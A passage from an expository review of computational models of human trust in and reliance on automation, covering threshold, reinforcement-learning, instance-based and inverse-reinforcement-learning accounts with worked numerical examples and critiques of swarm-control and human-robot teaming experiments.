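Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran the pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days, with faults that affected either automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. They chose the parameters partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures overstate how well the model would predict new behaviour. They also changed the parameters one at a time in the condition with the best fit, which is more informative than the figures for variance.

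| Change to the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Trust matches belief at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| Belief matches capability at once (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Belief barely responds (b₁ = 100) | 35% |

The threshold accounts for most of the model's fit. Participants typically spent a whole trial in one mode, whereas simulated operators without a threshold kept switching. Gradual learning adds very little, since the fit is about as good when either belief or trust adjusts immediately. Participants clearly responded to changes in capability, but these data are poor evidence that they learned about those changes by a delta rule.

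In the simulations, the chance of using the automation rises with trust minus self-confidence (P) along an S-shaped curve, 1/[1 + exp(−5.13·(P + 0.09))]. This is the formula for noisy rationality with κ at about 5 and a slight bias towards automation. Noisy rationality and the threshold account therefore predict the same rate of automation use at a given level of preference, but different sequences of choices. Under noisy rationality, each choice is a fresh draw, while an operator with a threshold tends to stay in the same mode.

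Some experiments contradict the idea that people compare trust with self-confidence. Williams and colleagues cite a signal-detection task in which participants relied on the system although they trusted it less than themselves, and another study in which operators with high trust and high self-confidence tended to prefer more automation. Their model, fitted to 340 people playing a game with automated assistance, also departs from this idea in some cases. It treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states that affect each other, and contains no reward function.

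### A reinforcement learner at the wheel

Gao and Lee feed the true capabilities into their model, which cannot do the task itself. In *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020) built a simulated driver that must learn from its own results which mode works better. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind that includes the time people need to see and move. The driver follows if-then rules, such as "if the vehicle is left of the goal, press the right arrow", and each rule takes 50 milliseconds to apply.

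Each rule i has a utility Uᵢ, which moves towards the reward that follows its use:

Uᵢ(n) = Uᵢ(n−1) + α·[Rᵢ(n) − Uᵢ(n−1)]

When several rules apply, the chance of choosing rule i is

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ/(√2·s)) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/(√2·s))

where s sets the amount of noise. This is noisy rationality again, with κ = 1/(√2·s) and learned utilities in place of known expected rewards. In the simulations, however, Morita and colleagues left the noise at its default of zero. The rule with the highest utility then always wins, as if κ were infinite. The learning rate α was 0.2.

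The human data came from an earlier experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, in which 63 people steered a red circle along a winding line that scrolled down the screen. They could steer with the arrow keys or press the space bar to hand over to an automatic controller. In either mode, only some of the steering commands reached the circle. Each mode's success rate was set to one of five levels between 30 and 70%, and each of the 25 combinations lasted 40 seconds. People used the automation more when its success rate was higher and when their own was lower. They switched modes more often when both rates were low.

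In the simplest version of the model, the driver received a reward of 10 whenever it looked and found the vehicle on the line, and 0 whenever it found it off the line. This version had two problems. Pressing keys takes time, so the rules for manual steering collected rewards less often than the rules for automatic control. The driver also left a mode that was going badly without considering how well the other had worked.

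Morita and colleagues made two changes. First, they dealt with the timing problem by basing the reward on elapsed time. A driver on the line receives 48 points, the vehicle's maximum speed in pixels per second, for each second since the last reward. Off the line, the reward is only the sideways distance the vehicle has moved. Second, they restricted switching between the modes. The utility of staying in automatic control represents trust, and that of staying in manual control represents self-confidence. The driver can switch to automatic only if trust is at least as high as self-confidence, and to manual only if the reverse is true.

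They ran each version 500 times. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the human results that each version reproduced.

| Version | Time on the line | Use of automation | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Gate only | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Reward by elapsed time only | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Both changes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Without the time-based reward, the success rate of manual control did not affect how much the simulated driver used the automation, although it clearly affected how much people did. The full model reproduced all the main trends but still switched modes more often than people. A threshold like Gao and Lee's might reduce the switching, since the model can currently switch as soon as trust rises above or falls below self-confidence.

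The high R² values show that a reward-driven learner can end up with roughly human patterns of use, but they are weaker evidence that people learn this way. All three measures are totals over 40 seconds, averaged across people, so they give little information about how anyone's learning progressed. All four versions learn from reward, and none was compared with a driver who knew both success rates from the start. Such a driver would also use the automation more when its success rate was higher.

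Morita and colleagues tried two reward schemes and kept the one that fitted better, which is a small step towards inferring a reward from behaviour. But both schemes reward staying on the line and differ mainly in how they spread credit over time, so the better fit is weak evidence of what the participants wanted.

### Remembering cases

A person might also decide by recalling similar occasions, without keeping a running value for each option. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues (2020) modelled this, also in ACT-R, in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*. Each instance in the model's memory records a situation, a choice and an outcome.

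The study modelled 16 people who each searched aerial images for a target in 572 trials. On every trial, participants chose between an automated assistant and a human commander. The assistant immediately showed an arrow meant to point to the target, but it was right only 70% of the time. The commander's arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear. Before choosing, participants saw how old the assistant's data were, how many sensors had supplied them, or both. The assistant failed if its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

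For each option, the model retrieves past instances and blends their outcomes into one expected search time. An instance counts more if it resembles the current situation and if similar experiences are frequent and recent. Each experience adds t^(−0.5) to an instance's strength, where t is the experience's age, so an experience four times as old adds half as much. The model then picks the option with the shorter expected search time.

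In the instances that the researchers supplied at the start, a search took 3 seconds with a correct arrow from the assistant, 15 seconds with a wrong one, and 8 seconds with the commander. At 70% reliability, the assistant averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.6 seconds, so it is the better choice for someone who ignores the cues. The commander is better whenever the chance of a correct arrow is below 58%, as it is when the cues reveal a single sensor.

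Blaha and colleagues used the standard ACT-R values for the model's numerical parameters rather than tuning them to the data, which makes its successes more impressive than those of a fitted model. People usually chose the assistant on trials where it would be right, and the model did the same in all conditions. When only one cue was available, people were better than the model at saving the commander for trials on which the assistant would have failed, perhaps because they remembered what they had learned in other conditions.

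The model has no variable for trust, but the researchers could calculate its general expectation of the assistant's reliability by blending its memories without specifying a situation. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) reports expectations of 77 to 81% across conditions, compared with average human ratings of 74 to 82%. Both are above the true 70%, probably because the model and the participants mostly chose the assistant when the cues were favourable, so their memories of it came mostly from trials on which it was more reliable than average. When the model chose the assistant, the assistant was right 77 to 82% of the time.

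Lebiere and colleagues also simulated extra failures. Spreading these evenly over the session raised the model's use of the commander from 28 to 40% in the condition that showed only the age of the data. Concentrating them in the first third raised it to 49%, while concentrating them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out. Early failures have a larger effect because the model has few memories of success to weigh against them. Lebiere and colleagues have not tested this prediction on people.

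### Memory, foresight and goals

The three models agree on many of the broad patterns in human reliance, but they presuppose different kinds of people.

| Model | What the person remembers | How far ahead she looks | What she is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Lee | A belief about each mode, plus trust and self-confidence | Not at all | The more capable mode |
| Morita and colleagues | One utility for each rule | Not at all; she repeats what has paid | Time on the line |
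| Blaha and colleagues | Every past case, fading with age | To the end of the current search | A short search |

A person who remembers cases can adapt to a new goal more easily than one who stores only utilities. If accuracy became more important than speed, the searcher could consult the reliability recorded in her old cases. The simulated driver would have to learn new utilities, because the old ones record only how much reward the driver received, not what happened.

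None of the models plans ahead. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, normally adds the estimated value of the best next action to each reward, which lets an agent accept a loss now for a gain later. Morita and colleagues equate the update for their simulated driver with Q-learning, but their update has no such term. None of these simulated people would ever use the automation just to find out how good it is, which matters when using a machine is the only way to learn about it.

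### When only users see the results

Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can assess without relying on it, such as an air traffic controller's radar, from automation they can assess only by using it, such as a photocopier's sorting function. In their simulations, operators returned to the first kind fairly soon after it recovered from a fault. With the second kind, many operators stayed in manual control because they could not tell that it had recovered. Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why trust in a faulty pump never fully recovered in Lee and Moray's work, while people in other studies went back to repaired automation without delay.

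Suppose the customs officer has to request the software's marking for each parcel, so she learns how accurate it is only by using it. She knows that she is right 60% of the time on her own. The software is right 80% of the time, and her initial estimate of its accuracy is also 80%. She updates this estimate by a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.35 and always picks whichever option she currently thinks is more accurate.

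If the software gets the first parcel wrong, her estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, which is below 0.6, so she stops requesting markings. Her estimate then stays at 0.52, and she makes 40 mistakes per hundred parcels instead of 20. An error on the second or third parcel would also make her stop, and the chance of at least one error in the first three is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. After a longer run of successes, she can keep requesting markings after one error, but not after two in a row, because even an estimate of 1 would drop to 0.42. Two errors in a row first occur after 30 parcels on average, so she will eventually stop using software that is more accurate than she is.

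If she could see the markings without requesting them, the next correct one would raise her estimate from 0.52 to 0.69, and she would start using the software again. She would also correct the opposite mistake. If the software were right only 40% of the time but she believed it was right 80% of the time, she would keep using it, see it fail, and stop. She cares only about accuracy, but an observer who assumed that she knew the software's true reliability might conclude from her refusals that she did not care about accuracy.

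Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They show that a learner who repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. The bias shrinks if the person learns more slowly or less precisely. With a learning rate of 0.03, the officer's estimate would fall from 0.8 to below 0.6 only after ten errors in a row. Noisy choice also helps, because at κ = 20 an officer with an estimate of 0.52 would still use the software for about one parcel in six, and so could discover her mistake.

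Denrell and March point out that such protection also keeps people using options that really are bad. An officer who learns slowly would be slow to give up on software that had become unreliable.

The bias can appear even if the person never abandons the automation completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The true average is zero. A first average of +1 shrinks, on average, to about 0.17 after ten more results, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more. Further results therefore correct bad first impressions less than good ones. If results have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. Denrell proves that a delta rule produces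 the same kind of bias.

Ideal Bayesian learning solves only part of this problem. If many officers each have a different program, know how quality varies across programs, and update by Bayes' rule, their final beliefs will be correct on average, however they decide how much to use the software. But Denrell shows that if they use it more when it starts well, and if quality and results follow normal distributions, most of them will end up rating their program below the average quality. The average belief stays correct because a few very favourable beliefs balance many mildly unfavourable ones. A survey could therefore find that most people underrate their software even though everyone had updated correctly on the evidence.

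A learner who plans ahead would sometimes use the automation to learn about it. Comparing trust with self-confidence, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes as a classic view of delegation, leaves out the value of this information. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns only about the one she chose. In preliminary simulations, a learner that gave a bonus to less-tried options came to delegate optimally. The paper warns that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high. An officer might reasonably refuse to let a few dangerous parcels through to get a better estimate. Exploring also means giving up some reward even when stakes are low, so the best policy may be to stop while still unsure, and a person who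 follows it can end up avoiding good automation. Under-reliance alone therefore does not show that someone is failing to maximise reward.

It is unclear how often this happens with real automation. Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individual choices, but many experiments on automation rule it out by design. In the vessel experiments, for instance, participants learned the right answer whether or not they accepted the advice.

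In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, they went along with the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. People who begin with high trust and never see the results can therefore go on over-relying, while people who see results only when they use the automation are more likely to drift into under-reliance.

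Selective feedback can also distort self-confidence. In Gao and Lee's plant, operators could judge their skill at manual control only by switching to it, so those who initially underestimated themselves had little chance to correct the mistake.

The low opinion may become true, because skills fade without practice. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a mathematical model in which people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, improve at the tasks they do themselves, and lose skill as they delegate. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an AI has a skill of 0.5 and a person who delegates 30% of her tasks to it has a skill of 0.4. With the model's default settings, delegation improves her results at first. But she increases her delegation before her own skill can overtake the AI's, and eventually delegates everything and has no skill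 left. Without the AI, her skill would eventually have reached 1. She loses out in the long run because she keeps adjusting to whichever currently performs better, which is a sensible response to the results she sees. Someone who starts with more skill or delegates less can avoid this, and a small difference at the start may decide the outcome. The model is not fitted to human data.

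## Inferring a reward function from reported trust

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction from these forward models. Its most literal application to trust concerns people who steer swarms of simulated robots. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) model trust as a Markov decision process, learn an operator's behaviour from a single demonstration, and use that behaviour to predict how much the operator trusts the swarm. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to swarms that partly or wholly steer themselves.

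### The swarm experiment

A robotic swarm consists of many simple robots that follow local rules, such as moving in the same direction as their neighbours. An operator directs the swarm as a whole, and the robots may need several seconds to line up. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (2018), Nam, Li and colleagues had 20 people with no experience of swarms use 32 robots to search a simulated area, 200 metres square, for 100 hidden targets. Participants steered the robots by dragging a line across the screen in the desired direction.

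Each operator completed three five-minute trials at each of three levels of autonomy. Under manual control, the operator chose every heading. Under autonomous control, a search algorithm chose the headings and the operator only watched. Under mixed control, either the operator or the algorithm could choose them. If the swarm found fewer than three targets in 15 seconds, the program showed a warning, and if the results stayed poor, it recommended switching between manual and automatic search. If the operator had not switched ten seconds later, the program did so, though she could reverse the change.

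Participants reported their trust on a slider from −10 (strong distrust) to +10 (strong trust). The program prompted them for a rating every 30 seconds, and they could also move the slider whenever their trust changed.

| Control | Average trust | Targets found | Correlation between trust and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.09 | 74.3 | −0.08 |
| Mixed | 4.01 | 66.4 | −0.01 |
| Autonomous | 2.57 | 55.6 | 0.14 |

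Across the three levels, average trust was higher where the swarm found more targets, but within each level trust had almost no relation to performance. Nam and colleagues suggest that people cannot easily see how well a swarm is doing, especially while steering it. Even the differences between levels may not reflect performance, since people gave the highest ratings where the machine decided the least. Under mixed control, ratings did not differ significantly between manual search (4.06) and automatic search (3.71), perhaps because people cared mainly about being able to take over.

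### From drawn lines to predicted trust

Because performance explained the ratings poorly, the trust model relies on how the swarm looks. Sixty times a second, the program logged the slider's position, the number of targets found, the angle and length of any line the operator drew, and several measures of the swarm's shape. The two most important of these measures are heading variance, which is the extent to which the robots point in different directions, and convex hull area, which is the area inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around all the robots.

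An operator may draw a new line because the swarm is straying or because she wants to search somewhere else. Only the first reason suggests a loss of trust. In the 2017 study, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two cases by the length of the line. Lines shorter than 317 pixels count as interventions, which correct the swarm's heading, and longer ones count as changes of plan (Li, 2019, *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*).

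The later experiment offers only modest support for this reading. Under manual control, average trust was 4.79 during interventions and 5.11 at other times. Under mixed control, it was 3.45 during interventions and 4.04 at other times. The "other times" include every moment when the operator gave no command, so the comparison does not show that people who draw short lines trust the swarm less than people who draw long ones. The significance tests also counted each sixtieth of a second as a separate observation, for a total of more than a million. Nam and colleagues defend this by reporting low correlations within groups of observations, but people may leave the trust slider alone for half a minute, so successive readings can hardly be independent.

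Trust differed more according to who changed the search mode, averaging 1.86 when participants did and 3.95 when the program did. But participants almost never changed mode without a recommendation, which the program gave only when the swarm was finding few targets. How often they changed mode was also unrelated to how much they trusted the swarm.

According to Li, the state in the 2017 model consists of task performance, interventions and the swarm's physical condition. The best version in the 2020 paper distinguishes only two levels of heading variance and five of hull area, giving ten possible appearances of the swarm.

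The next step is to find a reward function for each operator. Dagdanov and colleagues identify the method in the 2020 paper as maximum-entropy IRL. It assumes that the probability of a sequence of states and actions, ξ, is proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the total reward along the sequence. This is noisy rationality with κ fixed at 1, applied to sequences instead of single choices. The algorithm starts with an initial reward function and calculates how much of each feature the resulting behaviour would contain on average. If the recorded behaviour contains more of some feature, such as a widely spread swarm, the algorithm raises the reward for that feature, repeating this until the averages match.

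The reward fitted to the log implies a pattern of behaviour, which the model uses to predict the operator's trust given the swarm's current features.

### Comparison with two rival models

Li compared this approach with two models that contain no reward. One is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Every second, it updates its estimate of trust, T, in two stages:

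T⁻(k) = T(k−1) + B·u(k−1)

T(k) = T⁻(k) + K·[z(k−τ) − C·T⁻(k)]

In the first stage, u counts the operator's interventions and the changes of search mode, and B sets their effects on trust. The second stage corrects the estimate using z, which records whether heading variance, hull area and the number of targets found rose or fell τ seconds earlier. C links these signals to trust, and K determines how strongly they shift the estimate. Li used the first two trials to fit B, C and τ separately for each person at each level of autonomy, and tested the predictions on the third.

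The other competing model is Xu and Dudek's Optimo, a dynamic Bayesian network that treats trust as a hidden state and updates a probability distribution over it as evidence arrives. The table gives the root-mean-square errors after Li rescaled the slider to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Mixed | Manual | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| IRL | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.174 |
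| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0.233 | 0.264 | 0.245 |

*A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* (Li, Lewis and Sycara, 2020) reports that the same method performed best, again using data from the 2018 experiment. An IRL error of 0.148 is about 3 points on the original slider, five times the difference in trust between interventions and other moments under mixed control.

The comparison is less even than it appears in the table. Li took the IRL errors from the 2020 paper instead of running that model again. The network's errors probably come from there too, because the reductions in error are nearly the same in both papers. The 2020 paper reports that IRL cut an existing model's error by at most 39.6% under manual control, 36.5% under mixed control and 28.8% under autonomous control, and the differences in Li's table are 39.8%, 36.5% and 29.0%. Li does not say whether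 the 2020 paper also reserved the third trial for testing.

The filter had an important advantage because Li gave it each person's average reported trust from the first two trials. People use rating scales differently, so this average alone might predict reported trust in the third trial quite well, but Li does not report how well. Without new evidence, the filter's estimate does not change, which suits a slider that people move only occasionally. The IRL model also learns a separate reward for each operator, but it is unclear how much that reward reflects the operator's usual rating.

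Optimo, however, lacked much of the information it needs. Xu and Dudek built it for a supervisor who watches a single drone and takes over when it fails. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, it combines the robot's performance with the supervisor's interventions, reports that trust has risen or fallen, and occasional ratings of trust. The swarm participants didn't report rises or falls in trust, and they intervened less often than Xu and Dudek's supervisors. Li also excluded the ratings from the test because the models had to predict them. Optimo therefore had to rely mainly on performance, which had almost no relation to trust in this task. Its large errors are weak evidence of how it would perform in the setting it was designed for.

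Li reports that the filter's advantage is significant at p < 0.001 in every comparison. If the spreads in Li's table are standard deviations across 20 people, a two-sample test of the filter against IRL gives p of about 0.05 for manual and mixed control, and about 0.01 for autonomous control. A test that paired each person's two errors might give a stronger result. The filter probably predicts better than the IRL model, but the two differ in their inputs, memory, delay and access to past ratings, and Li did not remove these differences one at a time to see which mattered.

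### Delay and accumulation

Li thinks memory is part of the explanation. In a Markov decision process, anything that affects the next step has to be in the current state. If the state describes only the swarm's present appearance, the model predicts the same trust whenever the swarm looks the same. An operator whose robots have just recovered from a minute of disorder may still be wary, but the model predicts the same trust for her as for an operator whose robots have behaved well for five minutes.

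This limitation comes from the choice of state, which a modeller can change. Adding the swarm's appearance ten seconds ago would allow for a ten-second delay, but would turn 10 possible appearances into 100 combinations. Accumulation is harder to represent this way, because recording the appearance in each of the last ten seconds would create ten billion combinations, far more than could be observed in the 300 seconds of a five-minute trial.

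A much more compact way to remember the past is to include in the state a running estimate of trust that each event moves up or down. This estimate can summarise everything relevant about the past. Chen and colleagues made trust a hidden part of the state for the robot that cleared a table. The Kalman filter also carries its estimate forward from one second to the next.

Dagdanov and colleagues also track trust separately from reward, which they inferred from a person's demonstrations. As their robot carried a tile past an obstacle, they added each moment's reward to a running total for either success or failure, giving older evidence less weight. Reward alone did not explain the trust ratings, since two of the robot's later attempts earned high rewards but lower trust than an earlier one.

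In five further tests, the combined model's estimates differed from the participant's final ratings by 0.2 to 9.3 percentage points. A model based only on whether the whole task succeeded was more accurate in the first two tests but was off by 18 to 19 points in the other three. All these results come from one 25-year-old man who had worked with robots. Still, the design is a more natural use of IRL, because a person who demonstrates a task is clearly trying to achieve something.

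The best-fitting delay in Li's filter was about ten seconds. Li attributes it to the swarm's slow response, the time people need to interpret what they see, and perhaps to their reporting a change in trust only once it is large enough. The rating schedule could also produce a delay of this size. If someone moves the slider only when the program asks, every 30 seconds, its position is 15 seconds out of date on average. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) write in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* that the literature lacks models of supervisors' trust that handle both intermittent communication and unequal responses to good and bad performance.

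### Does a trust rating earn a reward?

IRL explains behaviour by what a person gains from it. An operator who steers the swarm may find more targets, but it is hard to see what she gains by moving a trust slider. Participants received $10 for the session, and their ratings did not affect the swarm's behaviour. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe trust as an attitude and self-report as the most direct way to measure it, although all three also worked on the IRL models. On their view, a rating measures the operator's state of mind. Guo and Yang likewise model a rating as a random draw from a distribution that shifts with the robot's record, and their model needs no reward.

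One can still fit a reward to ratings. Suppose the customs officer says after each parcel whether she trusts the software. She says yes 90% of the time after a correct marking and 60% of the time after an error. Under noisy rationality with κ = 1, the reward for saying yes must exceed the reward for saying no by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 after a correct marking and by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 after an error. Planning ahead does not change these differences, because her answer does not affect the next parcel and so the expected future rewards are the same either way.

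The two reward gaps are the two percentages in another form. Any pair of percentages between 0 and 100 would have produced a pair of gaps, so the fit is no evidence that she answers in order to gain something. A reward function with fewer weights than there are situations could fit badly, but that might only mean that the modeller had chosen the wrong features, and a good fit could still come from a regular habit of rating. The reward function summarises a pattern in her answers and may help predict them, but it does not identify a goal.

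Steering commands and decisions to accept or reject advice are better suited to IRL than reported trust, because they have consequences that the person may care about. A reward inferred from steering might describe how the operator wants the swarm to look. Nam and colleagues suggest that participants preferred a widely spread swarm because it covers more ground. Under manual control, the swarm was indeed slightly more compact when people intervened (2,160 square metres, against 2,229 at other times), and its headings varied slightly more. Under mixed control, however, the swarm was larger and better aligned when the same people intervened, which would suggest the opposite preference.

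The search algorithm probably explains most of this reversal. Under mixed control, heading variance averaged 13.99 in manual search and 21.17 in automatic search, which ran 38% of the time. Weighting these averages by time gives 16.7, close to the 16.79 recorded when people were not intervening. During interventions the variance was 14.20, near the manual search average. Drawing a line switched the swarm to manual search, so the comparison is mostly between the two search modes. Anyone who fits a reward function to these data without including the search mode in the state could mistake the algorithm's behavior for the operator's preferences.

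Even a correct account of how the operator wants the swarm to look would not establish how much she trusts it. The swarm may look right only because she has just corrected it, and she may still distrust it. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues describe a simulated fire emergency in which even people who had rated a robot guide poorly followed it.

People may spread the swarm out only because this finds more targets, not because they value how it looks. An experimenter could test this by hiding the targets in tight clusters, where a compact swarm would find more of them. Operators who wanted targets should learn to keep the robots together, whereas a reward for spreading out, carried over from the original task, would predict that they keep spreading them. Li's test used another trial of the same task, in which both explanations predict much the same behaviour.

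Operators could use trust ratings to seek reward if machines responded to them. Nam and colleagues plan a swarm that adjusts its autonomy to the operator's trust. If the swarm measured trust by the slider rating, an operator who wanted more control could lower her rating to get it. IRL could then infer a real goal from the ratings, but they would no longer be a reliable measure of trust.

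## Inferring a person's priorities from accepted and rejected advice

A group at the University of Michigan has used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate, from a person's decisions to accept or reject advice, how much that person cares about avoiding injury compared with saving time. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the method with 12 students. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with 54 students in total.

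### Health against time

Participants play a soldier who searches 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside. A program, which the researchers call the robot, then advises the soldier whether to send in an armoured vehicle for protection. The robot also has some information about the sites that the soldier lacks. Deploying the vehicle takes about 15 seconds, and a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. After each site, participants see whether there was a gunman and rate their trust in the robot's advice from 0 to 100.

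In the version Bhat and colleagues describe in most detail, 23 of the 40 sites held gunmen and the soldier had 25 minutes. The soldier would have lost 115 points of health without any protection, and using it at every site would have taken ten minutes. Participants knew to limit the damage and finish quickly, but nobody told them how many seconds a point of health was worth.

The model gives each person a health weight w between 0 and 1. Time gets the rest of the weight:

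R = −w·(health cost) − (1 − w)·(time cost)

In their simulations, Bhat and colleagues set the penalties for an injury and a delay at 10 each. Using protection then always incurs a penalty of 10(1 − w), while going in without it incurs 10·w·d on average, where d is the chance of a gunman. Protection is therefore better when d is above (1 − w)/w, which is 11% for someone with w = 0.9 and 43% for someone with w = 0.7. Someone with w = 0.5 or less never gains by using it. With these penalties fixed, learning a person's weight amounts to learning the threat level at which she starts to use protection.

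### Accepting outright or deciding alone

The choice rule, which Bhat and colleagues call the bounded rationality disuse model, combines two ways of deciding. With a probability equal to her trust, t, the person accepts the advice outright. Otherwise she ignores it and chooses for herself by noisy rationality. If q is the probability that her own choice happens to match the advice, then

P(accept) = t + (1 − t)·q

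P(reject) = (1 − t)·(1 − q)

The rule assumes reward-seeking only when she decides for herself. Accepting outright may still be sensible, since the robot knows more about the sites, but the model does not derive it from any reward. Her trust, t, also does not depend on what is at stake at a particular site. A customs officer with a trust of 0.8 who followed this rule would accept a "clear" marking at least 80% of the time, even for a parcel in which she could see the outline of a gun.

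### What one choice reveals

The robot estimates w by Bayesian IRL. After each choice the person makes, it multiplies the probability of each possible value of w by the chance that someone with that value would have made the same choice, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It uses the mean of the resulting distribution as its estimate.

Suppose the robot considers only two values, 0.9 and 0.3, and initially treats them as equally likely. The chance of a gunman is 0.5, the person's trust is 0.6, κ is 0.5, and the robot advises protection.

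| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with protection | −1.0 | −7.0 |
| Expected reward without protection | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Chance of choosing protection unaided (q) | 0.852 | 0.060 |
| Chance of accepting the advice | 0.941 | 0.624 |
| Chance of rejecting the advice | 0.059 | 0.376 |

If the person accepts the advice, the probability that her weight is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.941/(0.941 + 0.624), or about 0.60. If she rejects it, the probability falls to 0.059/(0.059 + 0.376), or about 0.14.

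Rejection tells the robot more because it can come about in only one way. Someone who rejects the advice must have decided for herself, so the factor 1 − t appears in the probability for both weights and cancels out:

(1 − t)(1 − 0.852) / [(1 − t)(1 − 0.060)] = 0.148/0.940 = 0.158

A rejection therefore shrinks the odds on the higher weight to about a sixth at any level of trust below 1. An acceptance can come from trust or from the person's own preference, and the robot cannot observe which. As trust approaches 1, almost everyone accepts regardless of their weight, so the robot learns almost nothing from an acceptance.

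| Trust | Probability of w = 0.9 after acceptance | Probability of w = 0.9 after rejection | Chance of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.5% |

At a trust of 0.9, one rejection outweighs 22 acceptances under the same conditions, but rejections are rare, so a robot that people trust will be slow to learn what they want.

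These calculations assume t is known. In the experiments, the robot estimated t partly from the ratings participants gave after every site. Without ratings, it would have to distinguish distrust from different priorities using only participants' choices, which is much harder.

### Judging advice by its outcome

Trust in this model follows the Beta rule, which counts successes and failures. Advice is a success if, given what was actually inside the site, following it yields at least as much reward as doing the opposite, under the person's own reward function.

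Her priorities affect this judgement less than the definition suggests. When there is a gunman, the penalty is 10(1 − w) with protection and 10w without it, so protection is the better choice for anyone with a weight above 0.5. When there is no gunman, protection wastes time for everybody. People with weights of 0.6 and 0.95 therefore agree on which advice succeeded and which failed, although they would start using protection at very different threat levels. Someone with a weight below 0.5 counts advice to go in unprotected as a success even if she is shot as a result.

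The model also assumes that the person weighs possible outcomes by their probabilities when she decides for herself, but judges the robot only by what happened. Suppose that she and the robot both have a weight of 0.95 and the chance of a gunman is 10%. Protection is the right choice for both of them, because 10% is above their threshold of about 5%. But 90% of the time there is no gunman, and she counts the advice as a failure. In the simulations of Bhat and colleagues, trust was generally very low when the human and the robot were both extremely averse to risk, even though their priorities matched. Yang and colleagues found in their picture experiment that people do show some of this outcome bias.

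Bhat and colleagues also simulated a robot that starts with a uniform distribution over w and uses its current estimate of w as its own weight. They compared it with a robot whose weight stays at 0.5. For simulated people with weights below 0.5, the two did about equally well. People with higher weights lost trust in the fixed robot as the threat level rose, while the adaptive robot largely kept their trust. The researchers conclude that shared priorities matter for trust mainly when the risk is high.

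However, the fixed robot is a weak baseline. With a weight of 0.5, it assigns a penalty of 5 to a delay and 5d to going in unprotected, so it favours going in unprotected however likely a gunman is. The simulated people also follow the same choice rule the robot uses to interpret them. The results therefore show what the model implies, and an experiment is needed to test whether people behave that way.

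### Three robots and 54 students

The experiments compared three versions of the robot:

- the non-learner, which assumes that the person's weight is the same as its own
- the non-adaptive learner, which estimates the person's weight and uses it to predict her trust and her choices, but still pursues its own reward
- the adaptive learner, which also adopts the estimated weight as its own

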